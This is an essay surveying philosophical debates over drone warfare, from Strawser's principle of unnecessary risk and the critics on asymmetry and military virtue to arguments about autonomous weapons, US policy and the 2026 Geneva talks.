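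McMahan replies that Kahn's view would rule out far too much. Soldiers who intervene to stop a massacre abroad are under no threat until they arrive, so self-defence cannot justify their first shot, whether they use a drone or a rifle. On Kahn's view, the killers could even remove the interveners' right to use force by ignoring them. Kahn allows intervention where the local parties are already fighting each other on roughly equal terms, but this still excludes rescuing the people who need it most, those who cannot fight back.

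That seems decisive against a justification based only on soldiers defending themselves and their comrades. A traditionalist could add a right to defend other people. Then the interveners may shoot, and so may a drone pilot in Nevada who protects someone else, so the paradox disappears. But the traditionalist would then have to accept the revisionist claim that soldiers' permission to kill depends partly on what they are fighting for, because defending villagers from a massacre is different from defending the men who carry it out.

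McMahan thus agrees with Strawser that the pilot's safety is an unambiguous good when the pilot fights justly. But he warns that nobody can restrict drones to people who fight justly. The same safety that encourages a government to stop a genocide also makes aggression less risky for the aggressor. He concludes that states must weigh the safety of just soldiers against the danger of making unjust war safer, and Strawser's principle does not help them do this. McMahan also concedes that if targeted killing is wrong, it counts against drones that they make it safer and more acceptable to voters.

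Police may normally kill only when a threat is imminent, but Strawser thinks this rule is a stand-in for asking whether the threat is probable and whether anything else would stop it. A terrorist whom the local authorities protect may therefore be a legitimate target before he acts. If so, even Kahn's policing rules would allow some drone strikes outside war zones, though only against people the attackers know a great deal about.

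### Asymmetry between whole sides

Strawser's reply deals with a pilot and a target, but several critics have applied the objection to war as a whole. In *Uninhabited aerial vehicles and the asymmetry objection*, Galliott (2012) argued that Strawser could not set aside the moral equality of soldiers so easily. He also claimed that if the asymmetry between two sides is great enough, the stronger may lose its justification for going to war at all and be left with only some kind of policing. In *Just War contra Drone Warfare*, Joshua Hall interprets Galliott's argument as one about proportionality. On this reading, if an enemy can barely hurt a country, a full war against that enemy may do more harm than the threat could justify.

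The revisionist reply does not defeat this version, because even people who are liable to attack should not be attacked in a war that does more harm than good. But the pilots' safety is poor evidence of how serious the threat is. Kuwait's pilots might have been perfectly safe in Saudi Arabia while Iraq occupied their whole country. Galliott needs a case in which the state and its people are almost as safe as its pilots, and drones alone do not make them that safe.

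Neil Renic's book *Asymmetric Killing* (2020) compares American drone campaigns with sniping and with bombing from crewed aircraft. According to a summary on the website of IFSH, a German peace research institute, the worry arises when a whole side fights across an entire conflict zone with almost no physical risk. A hidden sniper may be safe for an afternoon while the rest of his army remains at risk. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Asymmetric Killing* describes Renic's conclusion as a challenge to the coherence of the moral justifications for fighting. Both his approach and the traditionalist's appeal to comrades on the ground would make a drone strike in Afghanistan easier to defend than one in a country where the United States had only drones, though the distinction makes little difference for a revisionist.

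Uwe Steinhoff's chapter in Strawser's book considers asymmetry from the point of view of the people under the drones. According to the Toronto Review of Books' *Drones in Theory and in Practice*, he does not think drones are wrong in themselves, but he finds the imbalance of power alarming, partly because it seems to justify terrorism by the weaker side. A militant who cannot reach the pilots can presumably reach only civilians. Steinhoff also sees drones as the latest form of a long military imbalance between racist, imperialist whites and everyone else. In a passage that van der Linden quotes, he writes that the people attacked might feel treated "like cockroaches on the receiving side of pest control". Van der Linden thought Steinhoff was the only contributor who put drones in a global political setting.

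Strawser could rightly say that murdering civilians is wrong however weak the murderer's side is, but under his own principle he must still count the victims of such attacks. Olsthoorn cites reporting that a Pakistani Taliban commander claimed each drone attack brought him three or four suicide bombers, mostly from the victims' families. The commander had good reason to exaggerate, but if his claim is even partly true, it belongs in the calculation.

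### Military virtue at a distance

In *War without virtue?*, a chapter of Strawser's book, Sparrow (2013) leaves open whether drone strikes are wrong and asks how remote fighting affects soldiers' character, considering four virtues.

- **Courage:** pilots thousands of kilometres from the enemy have no physical danger to face. They may need moral courage to make decisions about life and death, but so do surgeons and ambulance drivers.
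- **Loyalty:** soldiers show it by taking risks for one another, and drone crews run none.
- **Honour:** it depends partly on the respect of enemies and local people, whom the crews never meet.
- **Mercy:** it requires compassion for a particular person, and Sparrow doubts that a video feed can convey enough of a person to support it. Decisions by committee also leave the pilot less room to spare anyone.

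He accepts that much of this applies to cruise missiles and high-altitude bombing too. He also admits, much as Strawser had argued, that crews at a safe distance may obey the laws of war more reliably. But he worries about the rest of the armed forces. Most wars will still need troops on the ground, and if a military comes to expect to fight without risk, those troops may lack the habits that restrain frightened young men with powerful weapons.

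Sparrow suggests that the sense of dishonour in remote killing may reflect a reasonable fear about the long run. As long as fighting takes courage, soldiers will fight only for causes they think worth the danger. Strawser had objected in "Moral Predators" that this reasoning would require states to give up any weapon that gave them a large advantage, and that it relied on shaky predictions. Sparrow replies that Strawser confuses unilateral disarmament with arms control. A single country might be foolish to give up its drones while others kept theirs, but all of them could have reason to agree on limits. Sparrow's reply seems right, but like the worry about a lower threshold for war, it does not change the commander's duty.

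The fullest recent answer comes from the philosophers Andrew Rebera and Nathan Wood, who argue in *Virtues and Rules in War* (2025) that Sparrow defines the virtues too narrowly. Many soldiers fear disgrace, or failing their comrades, more than death, so military courage has always been partly moral. Armies also train soldiers to be loyal to a regiment or a constitution, and a distant pilot can serve those as well as anyone. As for honour, the laws of war let soldiers fire on fleeing enemies because they may regroup and attack again. If that is not dishonourable, an opponent's momentary inability to shoot back can't make a killing dishonourable.

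The example of running soldiers has limited force because they may endanger their attackers an hour later, while a man in Waziristan will never endanger a pilot in Nevada. Rebera and Wood would do better to say that he may endanger somebody else. Sparrow has replied that moral courage is real but not distinctively military, which makes the dispute about courage partly about terminology.

There is some evidence about mercy. An early reply to the Guardian profile, in Salon (2012), objected that a person cannot surrender to a drone. In 2023 a Russian conscript, Ruslan Anitin, did so. Ukrainian drones had chased him through his trenches until he raised his hands and pleaded. The crew hesitated, suspecting a trick, but after officers conferred, a drone guided him to Ukrainian lines. The pilot who first made contact said that he felt sorry for Anitin even though he was an enemy who had "killed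 our boys". So a pilot can see enough of a person on a screen to feel compassion, and in this case the officers' joint decision saved a life.

But Rebera and Wood note that Ukrainian drone pilots work near the front and are in almost constant danger, so the case can't show how crews behave when they are completely safe. The surrender also required Ukrainian troops close enough to take a prisoner. A man who raised his hands to a Predator over Pakistan had nobody to surrender to, so Salon's objection still applies to such strikes.

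Olsthoorn thinks the attention to risk is misplaced, because soldiers are defined by their restraint in using violence. Drone crews can practise justice and moderation, which he therefore considers more important to the profession than physical courage. But he thinks the public's dislike of riskless killing still matters, because a military that ignores it may lose support at home and abroad, and so lose a war despite winning the battles. He thinks armed forces should explain why they use drones instead of insisting that nothing has changed.

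Rebera and Wood conclude that the pilot's safety brings stricter demands. Soldiers who have time to think and are not afraid for their lives should get hard decisions right more often, and they have fewer excuses when they get them wrong. An infantryman under fire who mistakes a farmer for a gunman may deserve some forgiveness, but a crew in Nevada that has watched the same farmer for six hours deserves much less.

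## From piloted drones to autonomous weapons

In 2010, Strawser answered the objection that drones will lead to autonomous weapons. He agreed that there are strong moral objections to such weapons, but denied that flying drones commits anyone to building them. A military can use drones and keep a human pilot in charge of every attack.

A harder version of the worry is that Strawser's own principle of unnecessary risk requires the military to go beyond piloted drones. If commanders must not expose their people to needless lethal risk, a machine that needs no pilot may look even better than one with a pilot in Nevada. Strawser replied, in a passage that Erich Riesen quotes on the Blog of the APA, that strong enough reasons can override the principle, and he thought the "principled objections" to autonomous weapons were strong enough.

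Some readers have missed the distinction between piloted drones and autonomous weapons. IEET's *The Ethics of A.I. on the Battlefield Are Less Clear-Cut* (2016) reproduces a talk in which the speaker defends research on killer robots, praises Strawser's paper, and recalls its title as "the moral requirement to deploy autonomous drones".

### How much safety autonomy adds

The principle supports autonomous weapons less than that speaker supposed, because it gives a commander no reason to remove a crew that already faces no lethal risk. In the earlier worked example, no pilots die when drones are piloted remotely, so autonomous drones could not save any more pilots. Riesen raises the point himself, asking whether anyone can be safer than a crew that bombs from a bunker in Nevada.

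But many drone pilots work near the front rather than in Nevada. Ukrainian crews, for example, might be able to launch a weapon that found its own targets and then leave. A piloted drone is also of little use once the enemy jams its radio link, and the commander may then have to choose between an autonomous weapon and sending people. In such a war the principle counts heavily in favour of autonomy, and Strawser's objections have to outweigh the soldiers' lives at stake.

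### Disagreement in the 2013 book

In *Killing by Remote Control*, Stephen Kershnar called his chapter "Autonomous Weapons Pose No Moral Problems", while George Lucas treated the moral challenges of lethal autonomy as a matter for engineering and industry. In a line that Riesen quotes, Lucas holds that morality and legality belong to "the system as a whole, not solely its machine components". If so, the weapon's lack of a conscience matters little, provided the people who design, test and launch it do their jobs properly.

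In his foreword, McMahan was more doubtful about weapons programmed in advance, because no sensor can detect whether someone is liable to attack. A camera can detect a rifle or a uniform, but not whether the person is responsible for an unjust threat.

This is true, but a drone crew can't see it either. The crew relies on somebody's judgement that its side's war is just and that enemy soldiers are therefore mostly liable, and a commander could make the same judgement before launching an autonomous weapon. Human pilots and autonomous weapons differ in how they handle unusual cases. Suppose a Kuwaiti drone in 1990 finds an armed Iraqi soldier carrying an injured Kuwaiti child towards a clinic. A human pilot would probably see at once why that matters. An autonomous weapon would hold fire only if its makers had foreseen such a case or trained it on similar enough ones.

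### Whether rules can capture moral judgement

Strawser took up this problem with Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins in "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015). They wanted an objection that better technology could not remove, which ruled out complaints about poor target recognition. They also hoped to avoid condemning driverless cars along with weapons. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) sets out the first of their two objections roughly like this:

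1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if people can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules.
2. People cannot reduce moral judgement to a list of rules.
3. So an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

The first premise comes from a picture of computers as machines that follow step-by-step instructions. For the second, the three authors cite philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however carefully someone wrote a moral code, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. They suggest that moral judgement might instead need practical wisdom, conscious experience, or the ability to adjust general principles and verdicts on particular cases until they fit together. They don't choose among these accounts, and claim only that a programmed machine could have none of these things. They admit that they may be mistaken, but say that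 if they are right, the claim holds "in every possible world where there are minds and morality".

The first premise has become less plausible. Philosophical Disquisitions objected at the time that it ignored machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in many examples instead of following rules that someone has written out. Today's leading AI systems work this way. The 2015 paper was about weapons with narrow abilities, which could not play chess, diagnose an illness or pass for a human in conversation. AI systems can now do all of these things.

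McDowell was writing about rules that a person could state and apply, such as those in a code of conduct. In that sense of "rule", the first premise is false, because a trained system's output follows from billions of stored numbers and some fixed arithmetic, which nobody could state or apply. A defender of the premise could say that the system is still a program, so in a sense it follows rules. But if any calculation counts as a rule, the second premise is unproven, since human brains may work by calculation too.

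A trained weapon might still judge badly. It might learn to treat every man standing near a certain kind of truck as a fighter, and its makers might not find out until it killed a civilian mechanic. That risk is a good reason for caution, but better training and testing could reduce it, and the authors wanted an objection that would hold regardless of technical progress. They could argue that moral judgement requires conscious experience, and Semler (2025) lists their paper among those that make this claim. But the objection would then depend on a disputed theory of mind, which is a weak basis for deciding what an army may buy.

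### Killing for the right reasons

The second objection grants that a machine might choose its targets as well as a good soldier does. Strawser and his co-authors argue that it still would not act for the right reasons. On the accounts they draw on, acting for a reason requires something like a belief that a consideration counts in favour of the act, or at least finding that consideration striking. They think machines are capable of neither. A machine might spare a man with his hands up, but not because it understood why surrender matters.

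They support this with two imagined soldiers. One is a sociopath who cannot appreciate moral reasons but follows the rules and kills only legitimate targets. The other is a racist who also follows the rules, but fights in a just war because he wants to kill members of the group he hates. The authors expect most people to be uneasy about sending either man to fight. They accept that some sociopaths will always get into armies, but think it would be much worse for a state to deploy them in large numbers as a matter of policy, and they compare fielding autonomous weapons to such a policy.

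The racist soldier is a poor comparison, because a machine doesn't hate anyone. The sociopath is a closer one, though some of the unease about him surely comes from a suspicion that he won't follow the rules for long. A revisionist also has to explain who is wronged when the right motive is missing. If an invading soldier is liable to attack, he presumably does not regain his rights when his attacker has the wrong motive. Strawser himself relied on liability when he argued that a pilot's safety is not unjust to the target. He could answer that an act may be morally worse without wronging its victim. That is plausible, but this kind of defect seems minor compared with a difference in how many innocent people die.

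Philosophical Disquisitions illustrates the problem with a human soldier who has sound moral judgement but picks the wrong target 20 percent of the time, and a machine that picks the wrong target 5 percent of the time. Over 100 attacks, choosing the soldier over the machine would mean fifteen more wrong targets.

The authors present their objection as a pro tanto reason, which other reasons can outweigh, for instance if the weapon makes far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. They discuss a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians. Their objection applies to this mine but not to an ordinary one, because the new mine would choose whom to kill and would do so without the right reasons. They grant that it would still be better at sparing civilians.

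They concede even more in another note, where they quote the principle of unnecessary risk from "Moral Predators" and say that there is "clearly an analogous argument" for a moral obligation to deploy fully autonomous weapons. They call such arguments "compelling" and leave them for another occasion. So by 2015 Strawser thought there were strong reasons on both sides and was not defending an absolute ban. The paper gives no method for weighing those reasons.

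Heller (2023) argues that autonomous weapons will eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. He says critics compare these weapons with an ideal soldier who sees accurately and never panics, while real soldiers are biased, frightened and tired. If he is right, the exception that Strawser and his co-authors allow will become the normal case. But a weapon with a good average record could still make terrible mistakes in rare situations, so the comparison with soldiers has to include those too.

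In their 2015 paper, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser distinguish driverless cars from autonomous weapons by how often the machine decides who lives. A car may face such a choice in a rare emergency, but it mostly just drives where its passengers choose to go, and it promises to save lives by reacting faster and making fewer mistakes. An autonomous weapon would routinely decide whom to kill. The difference is real but only one of degree, and they admit that any sound objection to the weapons may also count against other machines. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that almost every argument against the weapons also applies to driverless vehicles, and examines the 2015 paper as a possible exception. Purves and Jenkins later returned to the subject with Skerker, but without Strawser. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*,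 the three acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter morally whether a person or a machine kills a combatant.

### Riesen's wider principle

Riesen argues that anyone who accepts Strawser's case for drones should support developing autonomous weapons. Lethal risk alone doesn't support that conclusion, so he relies on his wider principle, which also covers psychological risk and moral risk, the danger of becoming culpable for a wrong. He assumes a weapon that follows the laws of war about as reliably as a piloted drone does on average. With such a weapon, fewer young people would make decisions to kill, and much of the blame for mistakes would move to commanders, manufacturers and the bodies that set acceptable error rates.

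Riesen supports this with a case about a house containing three terrorists and three civilians. Either one commander decides whether to bomb it, or a panel of eleven votes in secret. Riesen prefers the panel, even if it is no more likely to decide correctly, because it spreads the guilt. He compares guilt to pain: one unit of pain for each of a hundred people is better than a hundred units for one person. If, for illustration, the badness of guilt rose with the square of its amount, one person carrying eleven units would suffer a harm of 121, while eleven people carrying one unit each would suffer a total of 11.

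The arithmetic works only if people who act together split the guilt between them, but two people who plan a murder together are not each guilty of half a murder. Van der Linden's complaint about drone crews, that people who share responsibility may feel little of it, also applies here. Riesen answers that a pilot who feels less responsible may become careless, whereas a machine can't. But the machine's designers and commanders can become careless, and the weapon's reliability depends on them.

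The psychological part of the argument needs evidence that autonomy would protect people. Lee's study of British Reaper teams suggests that distance does not keep crews detached from their targets, so it is plausible that killing harms the crews. But the study does not compare drone crews with people who launch or supervise autonomous weapons. Riesen, replying to a reader, calls it a "hunch" that sharing responsibility helps protect people from post-traumatic stress.

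Strawser and his co-authors had already considered this kind of benefit in 2015. They noted that neither a sociopath nor a machine suffers from making hard moral choices, but denied that this alone makes either preferable to an ordinary soldier. They thought it showed how carefully a society must choose the people it asks to make such decisions. This view fits Strawser's later work on the moral exploitation of soldiers, though it offers little help to a pilot who is already suffering.

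Riesen objects that the 2015 paper treats a weapon as if it were a moral agent. He thinks people make the moral judgements in advance, about what counts as surrender or how much harm to civilians is acceptable, and the machine applies them. Whether it does so reliably has to be settled by testing, not philosophy. This argument works well for a weapon such as Israel's Harpy, which attacks only enemy radars, but less well for one that searches for people to attack in a town. Proportionality depends on what a particular target is worth at the moment of attack and who is standing nearby, and a commander can't know either the day before.

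Riesen also argues that a machine can hold fire until its target is confirmed, and perhaps disarm a gunman without killing him, because losing the machine costs money but kills no one. He admits that this applies to piloted drones too. It is also an awkward argument for lethal weapons, because if a machine can safely disarm people, there is less excuse for building it to kill them.

### Controlling who buys armed drones

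McMahan warned that nobody can restrict drones to people who fight justly. Strawser has since worked on a small part of that problem. Lechterman, Strawser and Whetham (2025) developed a framework for a drone start-up that asked for help with its terms of sale. The framework, presented in *Ethical Safeguards for Sales of Weaponizable Technology*, combines just war theory, humanitarian law and philosophical work on responsibility, and uses objective measures to reduce the risk of misuse. They think other sellers could adopt parts of it.

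This shifts the moral decision from the commander to the seller. "Moral Predators" assumes a just war and says which aircraft to send, while a company has to decide whether to supply a buyer whose next war it can't foresee. The company can refuse a sale or stop servicing the drones, but it has much less power over a drone that already works without its help or a competitor that sells to anyone.

### American policy and the Geneva talks

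The US Defense Department uses roughly the usual definition of autonomous weapons, as weapons that operate without further human intervention once activated. Phillips criticises this definition for not distinguishing a munition that hunts radars from a machine that hunts people, although the moral objections to the second are much stronger. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the department's definitions because people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

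The department's 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, its main policy on these weapons, did not ban them. It required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could meet that standard by judging carefully where and when to launch a weapon, without approving each target. The policy therefore permits some weapons that Strawser and his co-authors object to.

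Armed forces have also become more open about wanting autonomous weapons. Sparrow recalled in *Robots and respect* that military spokespeople in the major industrial powers were once quick to distance themselves from the idea. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the American military's twelfth combatant command. It is not clear from the name alone how many of the command's weapons will choose their own targets. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials were still working out the details.

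International talks have not produced a binding limit. In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty among 128 countries, met in Geneva. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. But the convention works by consensus, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. She also cites two EU diplomats who said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey resisted binding rules.

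Early on Saturday 21 November the delegates agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may or may not be binding. An earlier draft had mentioned prohibitions and restrictions, but the final text did not. A group of government experts will report in 2028. In his 2010 reply, Strawser assumed that a military could adopt piloted drones without moving on to autonomous weapons. That is still possible, but for now it depends largely on each government's restraint.
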